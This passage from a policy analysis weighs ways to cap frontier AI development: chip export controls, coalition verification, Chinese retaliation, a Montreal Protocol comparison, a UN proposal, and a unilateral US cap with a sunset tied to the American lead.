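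Inside the coalition, members would check one another's data centres. They would also have to find out where exported chips went and who was renting them, since a company can train a model on chips in another country. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where Chinese companies had been able to use them in local data centres. CNA reports that the rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. An exempt company could still rent chips to a Chinese company if it didn't check who its customers were.

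China cannot get the existing chip restrictions lifted by accepting a cap, because the United States has no cap for it to join. Trump has suggested instead that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A coalition that wanted to pressure countries into joining would have to promise them chips for doing so and keep the restrictions on everyone else. Some members might hesitate to keep that promise, because the chips would strengthen a rival that could later leave.

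Restrictions also become less effective as outsiders learn to do without the coalition's products. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy with a licence, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. He belongs to the government that sets the restrictions, so he has an interest in presenting them as a success. If he is right, the coalition would have years to use its advantage, but China would still have good reason to spend heavily on closing the gap.

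China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The next month China responded with broad controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, and both sides then shelved their measures. An analyst quoted by CNA expects China to see the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, as a "pretty big red line". Amodei supports that bill and two others on chips. The measures that would best protect a coalition's lead could therefore end the talks through which he hopes to add China later.

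The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But joining became fairly cheap, because manufacturers found substitutes and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. China would have to give up much more to accept a permanent second place in AI, so a coalition would probably have to offer it the same cap as everyone else.

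The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a coalition of democracies cannot be enough if AI threatens the whole world. It proposes that the United Nations use experience from arms control to begin work on verification before the next major advance, and give a wider body the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. States outside the coalition would have more reason to trust that body than inspectors from their rivals. But the United States and China can each veto binding action in the UN Security Council, so the proposal would still depend on persuading both.

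### A national cap adopted alone

The United States could also cap its own developers without waiting for other countries. This would be the easiest design to check, because the government can inspect American data centres, demand company records and prosecute offenders without a treaty. ChinaTalk argues that its findings make regulation without China's agreement more practical, and it expects that Chinese companies would not gain all the revenue American companies lost.

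Companies could not withdraw from a national cap as they could from a voluntary one, but Congress could repeal it. A national cap would also be hard to pass for now. Democrats won both houses in the elections of 3 November, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development, but Trump could veto a cap. If a cap did pass, pressure to repeal it would probably be strongest when Chinese models began to catch up.

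Congress could prepare for that by deciding in advance when the cap would end. Aguirre's plan works in roughly this way, with the United States pausing first and warning that it may resume. Suppose the law lifted the cap once the American lead fell from six months to three. By the same calculation as before, that would happen after about six months if Chinese training compute grew fivefold a year and after about 15 months if it doubled each year. The rule would give the United States something to offer in negotiations, since China could keep the American cap in place by accepting one of its own.

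But someone would have to measure the lead fairly. American companies that wanted to escape the cap would have reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, and public tests tend to make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. China might also keep its best models secret. If the two countries failed to reach an agreement, the cap would end when they were almost level and each had the most to gain from racing.
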